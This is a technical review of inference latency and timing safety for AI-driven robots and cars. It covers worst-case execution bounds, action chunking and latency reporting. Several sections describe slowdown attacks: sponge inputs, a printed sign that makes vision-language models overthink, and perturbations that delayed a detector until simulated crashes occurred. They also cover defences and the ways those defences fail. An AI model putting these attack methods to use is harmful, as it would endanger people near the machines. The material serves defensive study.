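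Programs also compete for memory. Processor cores and GPUs often share memory channels, so a network that reads gigabytes of weights slows down when another program uses the same channels. Programs can push each other's data out of the cache, a small, fast memory. Some safety measures add to this competition. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a technique in which several different networks process the same input and vote on the result. This guards against one network's mistakes, but the networks compete for the GPU, and a vote that needs all of them has to wait for the slowest.

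Heat also affects how long the model takes, but more gradually. Processors lower their clock speed when they get too hot, and may stay slow for minutes. A short test in a cool laboratory won't show this, so the test has to run in the hottest conditions the machine will face and last until the temperature settles.

Page faults cause sudden delays. An operating system may not supply a piece of memory until a program first uses it, or may have moved that piece to disk. The program then stops until the system supplies it, which can take milliseconds if the data is on disk. Engineers can prevent most page faults by locking the program's memory in RAM and accessing all of it before the machine moves.

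Ordinary processors add jitter even when the GPU does most of the computing, because they usually start each GPU computation and wait for it to end. Interrupts and other programs can delay both steps. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) moved the repeating loop onto the GPU, so the processor starts it only once. In a camera-to-display system, this cut jitter from 4.83 to 0.66 ms.

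In a queue, one delay causes others. Alcon and colleagues show an example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. One lidar scan took unusually long to process, so the next one started late. That one was slow too, and two newer scans were overwritten before the software could read them. The software then went back to processing every scan, but each was older when processed than scans had been before the delay. A longer queue would have kept the two lost scans but made later ones even older.

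### Late cycles come in bursts

A control loop that runs 30 times a second completes 1,080,000 cycles in ten hours. If 0.1% are late, that makes 1,080 late cycles, and neither the average nor the 99th percentile will show them.

The effect of late cycles depends on how they are spaced. If each cycle had an independent 0.1% chance of being late, two late cycles in a row would occur about once in ten hours, and three in a row about once in a thousand ten-hour runs. But heat, background programs and bad Wi-Fi affect many neighbouring cycles. The same 1,080 late cycles could form 36 bursts of 30 without changing the percentiles, and in each burst a car at 20 m/s would travel 20 m without receiving a command on time.

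A percentile can also be too lenient a test of whether a model meets its deadline. DriveVLA-W0 met the van's deadline at the 95th percentile, although 7 of its 310 plans were late. For a ten-hour run of a 30 Hz loop, the 95th percentile does not show how long the slowest 54,000 cycles took.

Latency statistics leave out missing outputs, because a picture that never arrives has no latency. Couto and colleagues set their miniature car to process ten pictures a second, but it processed fewer than eight, with gaps of up to 1.04 s. Alcon and colleagues replayed the same 35-second recording through Apollo 1,000 times. It processed between 512 and 535 lidar scans per run, and runs that processed more scans did not take consistently longer. In one run the planner handled 511 messages, compared with at least 525 in every other run, but its total computing time looked normal. Alcon and colleagues recommend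 also recording how often each module runs, how often its inputs are refreshed, how long old data stays in use and how many messages are lost.

### Three ways to estimate the worst case

The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. Engineers estimate it in three main ways.

Static analysis derives the bound without running the program. It needs a complete account of the paths through the program and an accurate model of the hardware, including its caches and memory. The paths through a neural network are often easy to describe because it performs the same operations every time, but the hardware is hard to model. *Formal description of ML models* calls NVIDIA's GPUs "black-boxes processors" on which nobody can guarantee a worst-case time. Large networks make the analysis harder because they rely heavily on shared memory. A model that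 writes its answer word by word has no bound unless something limits the number of words.

Researchers can still bound some execution times. In *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) fix the order in which dependent GPU kernels run and derive a safe upper bound on how long the whole set takes. A bound like this is only as reliable as the times assumed for the individual kernels.

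Measurement-based analysis runs the program many times, takes the longest time observed and adds a margin. It assumes that the tests included conditions close to the worst, which is hard to ensure when the tester can't see or control the GPU's internal scheduling. Even if none of the 1,080,000 cycles in a ten-hour test is late, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,080,000 at 95% confidence, or about one late cycle every three hours, assuming that lateness is independent from cycle to cycle.

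Extreme-value statistics uses the slowest measurements to estimate times that are slower still. The analyst chooses a threshold u, which a fraction p_u of runs exceed, and fits a curve to the times above it. The time x that a run exceeds with a much smaller probability p is then

x = u + (s/ξ) · [(p_u/p)^ξ − 1]

where s sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum. At zero it thins out exponentially, so that x = u + s · ln(p_u/p), and above zero it thins out more slowly.

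Suppose one run in a thousand takes longer than 40 ms and s is 2 ms. The time exceeded once in a billion runs, or about every 9,300 hours at 30 Hz, depends strongly on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in a billion runs |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 49 ms |
| 0 | 68 ms |
| 0.2 | 188 ms |

An hour of testing at 30 Hz yields only about a hundred runs that take longer than 40 ms. With that many, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is barely small enough to distinguish the three rows.

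### Are probabilistic bounds safety evidence?

Supporters of extreme-value bounds can point out that on a closed GPU, the usual alternative is the longest observed time plus an arbitrary margin. A fitted curve at least has a stated probability and assumptions that others can test, and safety engineers already accept failure rates for hardware that breaks at random. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) found the method feasible and accurate for machine-learning programs. The method predicted network inference times better than training times, and did better over long horizons than short ones.

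The main objection is that the method assumes the machine will behave in use as it did in the test. If a certain mix of programs never ran during the test, the data don't include the delay it causes, and fitting a curve to them can't reveal it. The basic form of the method also assumes independent measurements, and bursts of delays violate that assumption. Corrections for dependence exist, but an engineer still can't calculate the chance of ten late cycles in a row by raising the chance of one to the tenth power.

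*Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) belongs to a line of work that uses inequalities instead of fitted tails. The simplest inequalities are safe for any distribution but extremely cautious. For a program with a mean of 20 ms and a standard deviation of 5 ms, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance of a run exceeding 158 seconds is at most one in a billion. The inequality also needs the true mean and standard deviation, so it doesn't solve the problem of conditions missing from the test.

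The critics seem right that a probabilistic bound cannot show that a network will never be late. The bound is better evidence of how often a fallback will have to act under the tested conditions, provided the fallback's timing doesn't depend on the same estimate.

### A language model and a motor controller on one chip

*Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a robot that runs a language model on its own hardware. The study simulated both the robot and the chip.

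In their first experiment, they delayed the robot's decisions in tasks where the scene keeps changing. The base delay was the time a small model takes to choose the next phase of a task, such as grasping, in a single pass. A model that writes out its decision piece by piece takes 10 to 20 times as long.

| Delay, as a multiple of the base | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | about 88% |
| 10 | 52% |
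| 20 | 28% |

Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the scene changing before the decision was ready. Performance hardly changed at first and then fell steeply, as it did with the delayed driving network that Weng and Yun tested. Song and colleagues give neither the base delay in milliseconds nor the number of trials, so the multiples can't be converted into a deadline for a real robot.

The second experiment ran the language model Qwen3-8B on the same processor as a small controller that has to send motor commands at regular intervals. When the language model's kernels ran to completion, the controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Storing some of the weights in faster memory on the chip only reduced this to 72%. The controller missed none when the chip also split long kernels into slices and let the controller run between them, and when the small single-pass model made the routine decisions.

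That last arrangement changed several things at once, but further results suggest that the slicing mattered most. The full design made the language model only 1.5 times as fast, but it cut the 99th percentile of response time by a factor of about 227. With faster memory but no slicing, long delays remained, because the scheduler could switch tasks only when a kernel ended, although it always chose the one with the earliest deadline. With the full design, every response shown met the 50 ms deadline, and the robot completed all 100 grasping and transport trials.

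The robot also falls back on the small controller when a decision is late or fails a check. Without slicing, the computation that delays the decision can delay this fallback too.

### Trading accuracy for time

If a network is too slow in the worst case, engineers can let it produce a rougher answer sooner. An early-exit network has extra output layers partway through and can stop at one of them when its confidence score is high enough. This lowers the average time but not the worst case, since a hard image may still go through every layer. To limit the worst case, the network has to stop when time runs out, whatever its confidence score.

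Imprecise computation divides the work into a mandatory part that produces a usable answer and optional parts that improve it. The scheduler reserves time for the mandatory part and uses whatever remains for the optional parts. Engineers then have to bound the running time of only the mandatory part and the longest optional stage that might be running at the deadline.

A system can also process the urgent parts of a picture first. For example, a lidar measures the distance to each object, the software works out how soon the car would reach it, and the network starts with the most urgent regions. At 20 m/s, a crate 50 m away comes before a parked car 200 m away. If an object has to wait, the software can replace its region with one from a newer picture. The weakness of this method is that an object the lidar misses gets no priority.

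Weng and Yun note that researchers have evaluated early-exit and similar networks on perception scores, not on how well a car drives with them. Their own two-resolution network is an exception. The lower resolution has three-quarters of the width and height, and so 56% of the pixels. Both use the same weights, except in the layers that normalise signals inside the network, which have separate settings for each resolution. The simulated car switched to high resolution within 5 m of a traffic light and back once it was more than 15 m away. Each setting had 12 runs:

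| Delay at low / high resolution | Result | Always low | Switching | Always high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 100 ms | Red lights run | 42 | 15 | 14 |
| | Runs with a collision | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 / 150 ms | Red lights run | 43 | 17 | 18 |
| | Runs with a collision | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Switching kept nearly all the benefit of high resolution at traffic lights. Elsewhere, it avoided most of the harm caused by a constant delay of 150 ms. The car crossed lane markings 10.8 times per route with switching, compared with 66.5 times when it always used high resolution. The differences of two or three collisions from the low-resolution car could be chance. Weng and Yun list robustness to jitter as an open question.

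### What a latency report must state

*The Robot Data Factory* (2026) discusses a typical published figure, NVIDIA's 27.9 ms for its robot network GR00T-N1.7. The figure covers inference on a data-centre GPU with one camera, and *The Robot Data Factory* notes that it doesn't establish a worst-case bound for the whole chain. Someone judging whether a machine is safe needs a report that states:

- **Where the clock starts and stops.** The start might be the exposure of the newest picture or of the oldest one in use. For DriveVLA-W0 on the van, this choice changed the 95th percentile from 1.01 to 2.01 s. The report should also give the error in comparing clocks.
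- **The conditions.** These include the exact computer, its temperature and power setting, the number of sensors, the version of the network and every other program running.
- **The size of the test.** A reader needs the number of cycles, the hours of operation and the scenes covered, including the hardest ones.
- **The slow end of the results.** Besides the median and high percentiles, this means the longest time and the number of cycles that missed the stated deadline.
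- **Bursts and gaps.** The report should give the longest run of late cycles, the longest time without a new usable output, the number of lost inputs, and the age of the data behind each command when the machine acts on it.
- **The basis of any worst-case figure.** If it is only the longest time observed, the report has to say so. If it comes from a model of the hardware or a fitted curve, the assumptions belong next to the number.

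## Inputs that make the model slow

Many models take longer on some pictures than others because a picture's content determines how much work the software has to do. A latency test can therefore miss the longest delays if its scenes are too easy, even when it runs on the right computer at the right temperature.

### Where the extra work comes from

An object detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and a filter removes the duplicates. The network does the same calculations for every picture, but the filter compares boxes with each other, so doubling the number of boxes can quadruple its work. A tracker then matches the remaining boxes to the objects it is already following. With 12 objects and 12 boxes there are 144 possible pairs, and with 60 of each there are 3,600. The tracker also keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector stops finding it,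 so one crowded moment can slow the processing of later pictures.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the time it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A reasoning model also generates intermediate steps before the answer, so it can take much longer on a confusing scene than on a plain one. Other networks refine a result until it is accurate enough, which takes more steps for difficult inputs. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that many such designs, including early-exit networks, save time on average but not on hard inputs.

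On the road, hard inputs are often the dangerous ones. Suppose a car's planner takes 0.2 s on an empty road and 0.6 s at a crowded crossing. At 10 m/s on a dry road, a crate that lands 50 m ahead leaves a reaction budget of 4.2 s, so either planning time is short enough. If somebody at the crossing steps out 12 m ahead, the budget is 0.37 s. A planning time of 0.2 s would be short enough, but the planner takes 0.6 s there, and the car hits the person at about 5 m/s even if nothing else adds any delay. Zhao and colleagues recorded the same pattern of delays in their fleet.

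A scene can also reduce how much delay is safe without slowing the model. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) describes a robot model that safely picked up a bowl and put it on a plate, even with 400 ms of inference delay, when the camera was where it had been in training. But a changed scene and a delay each use up some of the safety margin, so together they can cause harm even if neither would alone. Benchmarks that vary the scene usually assume instant inference, and tests of delay tend to use ordinary scenes, so neither would detect the combined effect.

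### Sponge examples

People can also slow a model down on purpose. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs that use much more computing time and energy than normal ones, although they are no larger. Language models often took about 30 times as long to process them. A 50-character text increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 ms to 6 s.

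Image classifiers were much less vulnerable. They resized every picture to the same dimensions and did nearly the same calculations for each one, so the best attacks raised energy use by only 1 to 3% in a simulation of specialised hardware. Since then, developers have given robots and cars vision systems that generate text or track many objects, and these have the same weakness as the translator.

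Shumailov and colleagues recommend sponge examples for routine safety testing even when engineers expect no attackers, because inputs that make a model very slow can also turn up by chance.

### A sign that slows a robot's decision

In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested whether readable text in a camera's view could slow a robot's decisions. They told three vision-language models to act as driving assistants and give a one-sentence decision. They then added one of four texts to each of 3,000 road images and compared response times with and without the text. In a separate test, they placed an A3 sign printed with text about 1.9 m from the camera of a small robotic vehicle in an office.

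| Model | Slowdown on road images, depending on the text | Slowdown with the printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times |

Han and colleagues used Gemma3 to find the texts, so its row shows what an attacker can do with a copy of the robot's model. The other two rows are better evidence of what an attacker can do without one. The printed-sign figures come from a single scene and three repetitions.

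The experiments caused no physical harm because they used still images and a static scene. In one example, a model took 8.2 s to answer when the added text was random, and 47.7 s when it was one of the four texts. A car at 50 km/h travels 114 m in 8.2 s, so this model could not have handled emergency braking even without an attack. The slowdown matters more for decisions that can normally wait a few seconds, such as whether a delivery robot should cross a road.

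### Simulated collisions

In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a moving car, though only in simulation. The car's detector, Pix2seq, lists the objects in a picture as tokens and stops when it generates an end marker. The attack made a barely visible change to the camera picture, such as a sticker might cause, and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. It increased the detector's average time per picture from about 0.1 s to 3.2 s, so in a 40-second drive the detector could process about 12 pictures instead of 400.

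In a car-following test, the car hit the vehicle ahead in all 40 runs with the attack and in none without it. In another test, the car drove through a red light without slowing down, but Chen and colleagues give no failure rate for that test.

The car's software tried to compensate for late detections by estimating where the other vehicle would be if it had kept its last known speed. Chen and colleagues note that such predictions commonly cover about 2 s, which is less than the 3.2 s delay.

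These results do not isolate the effect of delay, because the attack also falsified the detections. Running the car with correct detections that arrived 3.2 s late would have shown the effect of delay alone. The delay was probably enough to cause many of the collisions, since the driving network that Weng and Yun tested collided in most runs with a delay of only 200 ms. The simulated car also got all its information about other vehicles from this one detector, and a car with independent emergency braking might have stopped.

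### How much of the slowdown reaches the brakes

An attack on one stage of the software can look more dangerous than it is. If the stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times as slow, the whole chain becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times as slow, provided the stages run one after another and the others are unaffected. One attack on a tracker made tracking 454 times as slow on average but the whole vision system only 28 times as slow, which fits a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. If the chain normally takes T and has a deadline D, the attack causes a miss only if

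A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

With f = 0.06, T = 0.1 s and D = 0.25 s, the tracker would have to take more than 26 times as long.

Attacks that slow the model also face practical obstacles. The survey by Gu and colleagues discusses an independent evaluation of four published attacks on the filter that removes duplicate boxes. The attacks did not carry over from one version of a detector to another. According to the evaluation, the filter also cannot exceed even a 100 ms limit when it runs on a GPU, because the detector passes it only a limited number of boxes. The tracker that receives the filter's output has no such protection if its memory can keep growing.

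### Time and token budgets

The most direct defence is a hard limit on time or tokens, enforced by software outside the model. It works without detecting an attack, so it also covers scenes that are slow by chance. Prompting the model to be brief is much weaker, because the model may ignore the instruction. Training can help more, but it still doesn't guarantee a maximum. One method in the survey shortened a model's reasoning on school maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens and lost less than 0.2% in accuracy.

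A token limit also has to be low enough to cut off overlong outputs. In a count cited by the survey, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. A token limit doesn't fully determine the time, because each token takes longer when the model has more text to process or other programs are using the computer, so a machine with a deadline also needs a timer.

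A strict limit on processing time can cut off legitimate answers to difficult scenes. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring normal inputs, setting a threshold and returning an error message for anything slower. That protects a phone's battery, but it is not enough for a car, because an error message does not apply the brakes. For vehicles, they called for a design that can handle the worst case and, if necessary, a fallback way of driving.

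Forcing an early answer avoids the error message only if the model has something usable to return. In the robot example, the model generated about 15 tokens per second and reached its decision after 714. A one-second limit would have stopped it after about 15 tokens, before it reached a decision. Even the 115-token answer with random text would have taken about eight seconds. To meet the limit, the model would have to give a provisional action first, as in imprecise computation, and that action is likely to be worse in the scenes that most need reasoning.

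Han and colleagues also suggest switching to a smaller model that outputs only the decision when time is running out. The switch has to come early enough for the smaller model to finish. If 0.35 s is available for inference and the smaller model needs up to 0.10 s, the larger one has to stop after 0.25 s. The larger model loses that 0.10 s in every hard scene, even when it would have finished at 0.30 s with a better answer. The smaller model needs a limit too, because the same sign may slow it down. Qwen3-VL has less than a third as many parameters as Gemma3, and all four texts also slowed it.

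### Detecting a slow answer from its first tokens

Software could save time by recognising a slow answer as it begins. Han and colleagues scored the wording of the first 32 tokens and compared the score with the time the full answer took. Across 3,000 answers, the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean the score put the answers in exactly the right order. This probably overstates how well the method would work on a robot, because the answers came only from the texts that scored highest and lowest.

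Generating those 32 tokens took 2.5 to 3 s in the slow cases, so the warning would come too late for a car that must react within 0.83 s. It could still save a slower machine most of a 47-second wait.

The monitor may also cut off a long answer that a difficult scene required, and an attacker may find inputs that it misses. The survey reports that one attack on reasoning models got past three detectors in more than 98% of cases. Any check also takes time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a slow defence can lower the rate at which a robot updates its commands, and so cause the collisions it is meant to prevent.

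### How a cap can lose a pedestrian

For detectors and trackers, the equivalent of a token budget is a cap on the number of objects. The cap limits the duplicate filter's work only if it applies to the boxes entering the filter. Capping the boxes that leave the filter helps only the next stage, and only partly, because a tracker can still accumulate objects from many pictures.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put caps inside the tracker. TrackShield limits how many objects and boxes the tracker may compare in each picture. It also counts objects and matches, and if the counts stay abnormal, it deletes objects that look false. They tested it on street video with an attack that filled the tracker with objects that did not exist:

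| Condition | Objects in the tracker's memory | Tracking time per picture | Pictures that took over 50 ms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack or defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, caps and deletion | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The full defence nearly eliminated the missed deadlines, but it left fewer than two objects in memory, compared with about 20 in normal operation. TrackShield treats a short history as a sign that an object is false, so it deletes every new object while the alarm is active. In one replay, the alarm was active for 341 of 400 pictures, and TrackShield deleted all 1,361 objects that the tracker first registered in those pictures.

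If a pedestrian steps into the road during such an alarm, the tracker never adds them to its list. The planner receives the list on time and treats the road as clear. The defence has turned a timing failure into a content failure, which a watchdog that checks only for late outputs will not detect.

The attack does much of this damage by itself. Without the defence, it lowered a standard tracking score from 57 to 1, and *TrackShield* does not claim to restore accuracy. The attack barely worked on another video, where it made the whole system only 6% slower and raised the number of objects in memory from 42 to 50. But the defence then cut that number to 4.

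A cap can also drop people when nobody is attacking. Suppose a car's tracker accepts at most 20 boxes per picture because that was enough in nearly all the test footage. The car then passes a stadium as 30 people leave. If the software keeps the boxes the detector is most confident about, as TrackShield does, the ten it discards may include a half-hidden child at the kerb. Ranking objects by how soon the car would reach them would be safer, provided the distances are reliable.

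The software should also report when it reaches a cap, so the car can slow down. The survey warns that attackers can exploit such safety responses, and someone who can trigger the cap could hold up traffic.

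## Keeping the machine acting while a slow model computes

A time limit can stop a model from thinking for 47 seconds, but even an ordinary answer may take longer than one control cycle. A robot arm typically needs a new command every 10 to 100 ms. Many arms now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one call to such a model took 232 ms on a data-centre GPU, and the robot has to do something during that time.

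### Waiting, repeating or working ahead

Engineers count this delay in control steps:

d = latency / control period, rounded up

A 232 ms model call lasts 3 steps, rounded up, on a robot that needs 10 commands per second, and 12 steps on one that needs 50. Some papers round down, including *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). Their count is one lower because it leaves out the action the robot is just starting when it takes the picture.

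While the model computes, the robot can stand still, repeat its last command, or carry out actions that the model planned earlier. The last option requires action chunks, short sequences of future actions that the model outputs in one inference. In asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

The table compares these options for a 12-step call at 50 commands per second. The last column gives the longest time from an event in front of the camera to the first command that accounts for it, excluding camera and motor delays.

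| Method | During the call, the robot | Longest time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then execute 25 actions | stands still (32% of the time) | 0.98 s |
| Repeat the last command | keeps doing the same thing | 0.48 s |
| Execute a chunk, start a new call every 25 actions | continues its planned motion | 0.74 s |
| Execute a chunk, start a new call as soon as the last one ends | continues its planned motion | 0.48 s |

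Waiting for the model to finish is reasonable for an arm that can hold its position, and many robot developers do this by default. A car moving at 20 m/s or a robot balancing on one leg can't wait. Repeating the last command gives a fast response in theory, but *RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche et al., 2025) notes that it can work badly when the surroundings change.

If a model outputs actions in chunks and takes 12 steps to compute each chunk, the next call has to start while at least 12 actions remain, or the robot runs out. More generally, if the delay is d steps, a chunk has H actions and a new call starts every s actions, then s must lie between d and H − d. A 12-step delay therefore requires chunks of at least 24 actions.

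Chunks keep the robot moving, but on old information. An arm travelling at 0.5 m/s covers about 12 cm during a 232 ms call. If a new call starts every 25 actions, the robot finishes the last action it uses from each chunk 37 steps after the picture on which the chunk was based, and the arm has moved 37 cm by then. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) notes that delay also makes the robot use the later part of each chunk. In its example, the robot uses 8 actions from each 12-action chunk. A robot that waits for the model uses the first 8, but one that keeps moving through a 4-step delay uses the last 8, because the first 4 are out of date when the chunk arrives. Later actions are predictions further into the future and are usually less reliable.

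### Real-time chunking

Consecutive chunks may not fit together. Suppose an arm is passing above an obstacle when the model starts on a new chunk, and the new chunk passes below it. Switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them could send it into the obstacle. Black and colleagues designed real-time chunking to prevent this. It works with models that generate a chunk by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps:

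1. Once the robot has executed a minimum number of actions (25 of 50 in their robot tests), the software takes the newest observation and starts a call in the background.
2. It estimates the delay d as the longest of the last ten.
3. It freezes the next d actions of the current chunk, since the robot will execute them before the new chunk is ready.
4. At each noise-removal step, it pulls the new chunk towards the old one. The pull is strongest on the frozen actions, weaker on later ones, and zero where the old chunk has ended.
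5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, skipping the actions whose time has passed. The software records the actual delay for the next estimate.

The method resembles filling in a missing part of a photograph so that it matches the rest. For action number i, counting from 0, the strength of the pull is

- 1, if i < d
- c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1), if d ≤ i < H − s
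- 0, if i ≥ H − s.

With H = 16, s = 5 and d = 4, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weight then falls from 0.71 for the fifth action to 0.01 for the eleventh, and the last five have a weight of 0. Black and colleagues found that pulling only on the frozen actions worked somewhat worse, especially with short delays, because the new chunk could still switch to a different strategy.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with two-armed robots, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They ran 480 trials, some with an extra 100 or 200 ms of delay. The added delay did not reduce real-time chunking's speed or success, whereas robots that waited for the model became steadily slower. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so badly at both added delays that its protective stop activated. Real-time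 chunking also finished tasks sooner than waiting even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes.

These results are good evidence that the method keeps motion smooth, but weaker evidence that it keeps people safe. A pillow or a cable stays where it is while the model computes, and in every task except the candle the robot could try again after a mistake. The simulated tests did involve throwing, catching and balancing. Real-time chunking outperformed the alternatives in those tests, and its advantage grew with the delay, but the longest delay was only four steps.

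### Later methods

Real-time chunking adds some of the delay it is meant to hide, because joining the chunks takes extra computation. In the robot tests, it raised the model's computation time from 76 to 97 ms. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training. They gave the model the first few actions of a recorded movement, varying the number at random, and trained it to produce the rest. On a box-building and an espresso-making task, the new version performed about as well as the original, with a total latency of 108 ms instead of 135 ms. In simulation, it did better than the original at delays of two steps or more. The training covered delays only up to 200 ms.

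Both versions make the new chunk join the old one, but as Wu and colleagues note, neither explicitly accounts for how far the robot moves during the call. The VLASH method uses the pending actions to calculate where the robot will be when the new chunk starts, and gives the model that position. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts what the cameras will show by then. Another method, A2C2, leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that adjusts every action using the newest picture.

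Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four of these methods on the same simulated arm, with 400 trials at each delay:

| Method | Tasks completed without delay | With a 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks with no correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking, original | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, trained for up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
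| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH result is an upper limit because the simulation supplied the robot's true future position instead of a calculated one. A2C2 also did best on a set of fast-moving simulated tasks. With an 8-step delay, it solved over 90% of them, while uncorrected switching solved under 40%.

Agouzoul's result for the original method looks very different from the robot tests, where delays of up to about 16 steps did no measurable harm. This is probably partly because Agouzoul's arm executed all 50 actions of each chunk, while Black and colleagues started a new call after 25. The models and tasks also differed. An engineer therefore can't assume that a delay tolerated in either study would be tolerable on another robot.

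These methods differ in whether they can respond to something unexpected, which matters for safety. If somebody puts a hand in front of the arm just after a call starts, VLASH still calculates the correct position, but it uses a picture taken before the hand appeared. A2C2 can respond at the next step, because its small network receives a new picture each time. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a large model proposes several chunks in advance and a fast step uses the newest observation to choose among them and edit them. The small network must then be both on time and correct, but it may not have been trained on situations like a hand in front of the arm.

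*React When You Need To* (2026) observes that earlier methods usually call the model continuously or at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the scene, and proposes calling it when something changes instead. FASTER, described in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), is meant to shorten the wait for the first action of a chunk rather than for the whole chunk.

### Learning with the delay built in

A model that learns by trial and error can learn to allow for its own delay, but only if its input includes the actions still waiting to run. Suppose a balancing robot is leaning slightly to the left. If the pending commands will already push it upright, another push will topple it to the right. If they won't, the robot needs a push. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so a model that receives only those readings can't tell whether to push.

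According to El Asri and colleagues, adding pending actions to the controller's input works for transmission delays, where the controller still produces one action per step. With a slow model, the controller misses all the observations that arrive while it computes. Their method, RT-HCP, therefore adds the missed states and the pending actions to the input. It predicts the state in which the next actions will begin and plans from there.

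They tested it on a real pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. The pendulum needed a command every 20 ms:

| Controller | Time to compute | Actions needed per plan | Average time to swing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no planning) | 16 ms | 1 | 2.45 s |
| RT-HCP | 36 ms | 2 | 1.67 s |
| TD-MPC | 47 ms | 3 | 2.28 s |
| PETS | 156 ms | 8 | never succeeded |

RT-HCP, a hybrid planner, predicts motion with textbook equations for a pendulum and a small network that corrects for effects such as friction. A second network suggests actions and estimates their long-term value, so the planner needs to look only five steps ahead and can finish quickly. RT-HCP learned the task in 20 minutes of practice, compared with 33 for TD-MPC and 53 for TD3. PETS predicted the pendulum's motion better than TD-MPC did but still failed, which El Asri and colleagues attribute to its long computing time.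 They trained each controller only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

El Asri and colleagues also describe staggered inference, a method by Riemer and colleagues that runs several copies of a model at once, starting them at different times. With 12 copies of a model that takes 232 ms, one copy could finish at almost every step of a 50 Hz robot, but each command would still depend on a picture 232 ms old. Slower models need more copies, which is a problem on a robot with one small computer.

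### What training cannot recover

Huang and colleagues worked out how much of the harm from a delay more training can repair. They define risk as the average loss, such as collisions, when the model drives. Let R be a model's risk after any amount of further training, R\*(τ) the lowest risk that any model with the same sensors can reach when its outputs arrive τ seconds late, and R\*(0) the lowest risk without delay. Then

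R ≥ R\*(τ) ≥ R\*(0)

Training can reduce the difference between R and R\*(τ). It can't reduce the difference between R\*(τ) and R\*(0), which they call the latency gap.

The proof relies on the delayed model having strictly less information. A model with fresh pictures could ignore the newest ones and act exactly as the delayed model does, so the best fresh model can't be worse. It is better whenever the right action depends on something that happened during the delay.

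Suppose a car's plans arrive 1.5 s late. A lorry ahead travelling at a steady 10 m/s will have moved 15 m in that time, and a model can learn to allow for this. But if a crate falls off the lorry during those 1.5 s, none of the images used to make the plan will show it, and no amount of training data will help. Adding pending actions to the input can bring a model closer to R\*(τ), but it doesn't make the newest image any more recent. The result doesn't give the size of the gap, which may be close to zero on an empty road and large in a crowded street.

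The latency gap also depends on what the machine does while an output is late. If a car holds its last command and that command's acceleration is wrong by 2 m/s², the car is 0.25 m out of place after half a second and 2.25 m after 1.5 s, because the error grows with the square of the time. If the model instead outputs a plan, a path with times attached, a fast controller can correct the car's deviation from it at every step. Huang and colleagues show that the extra risk is then at most proportional to how much the plan would have changed during the delay, provided the fast controller reliably shrinks errors. When one network planned turns, the point in the plan that moved most shifted by an average of 1.36 m in half a second.

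Their simulations fit this result. A driving network called SimLingo collided on 80 to 90% of routes when it had to meet a 500 ms deadline and the car held its last command after each miss. In another test, they froze the camera picture for up to 1 or 3 s at random moments while the network kept planning with the car's current speed and position, and collisions stayed near their normal rate. This shows that fresh speed and position readings help, but few of the frozen moments would have coincided with a new hazard, so the test doesn't show that a car can safely drive on a three-second-old picture.

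On the test van, the difference was too small to measure. A safety driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes when the van followed plans and four times in 7.4 minutes when it held commands. An assessor who didn't know which method was in use attributed only one takeover to an outdated command, and it happened while the van was holding commands.

Adding asynchronous planning to a finished system can also fail outright. Huang and colleagues tried three add-on programs that do this. Two broke down before completing a route. With the third, the car covered 7% of the route length and collided every time. The controller that receives the plans has to be able to use outdated plans.

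### Checking a chunk while the robot executes it

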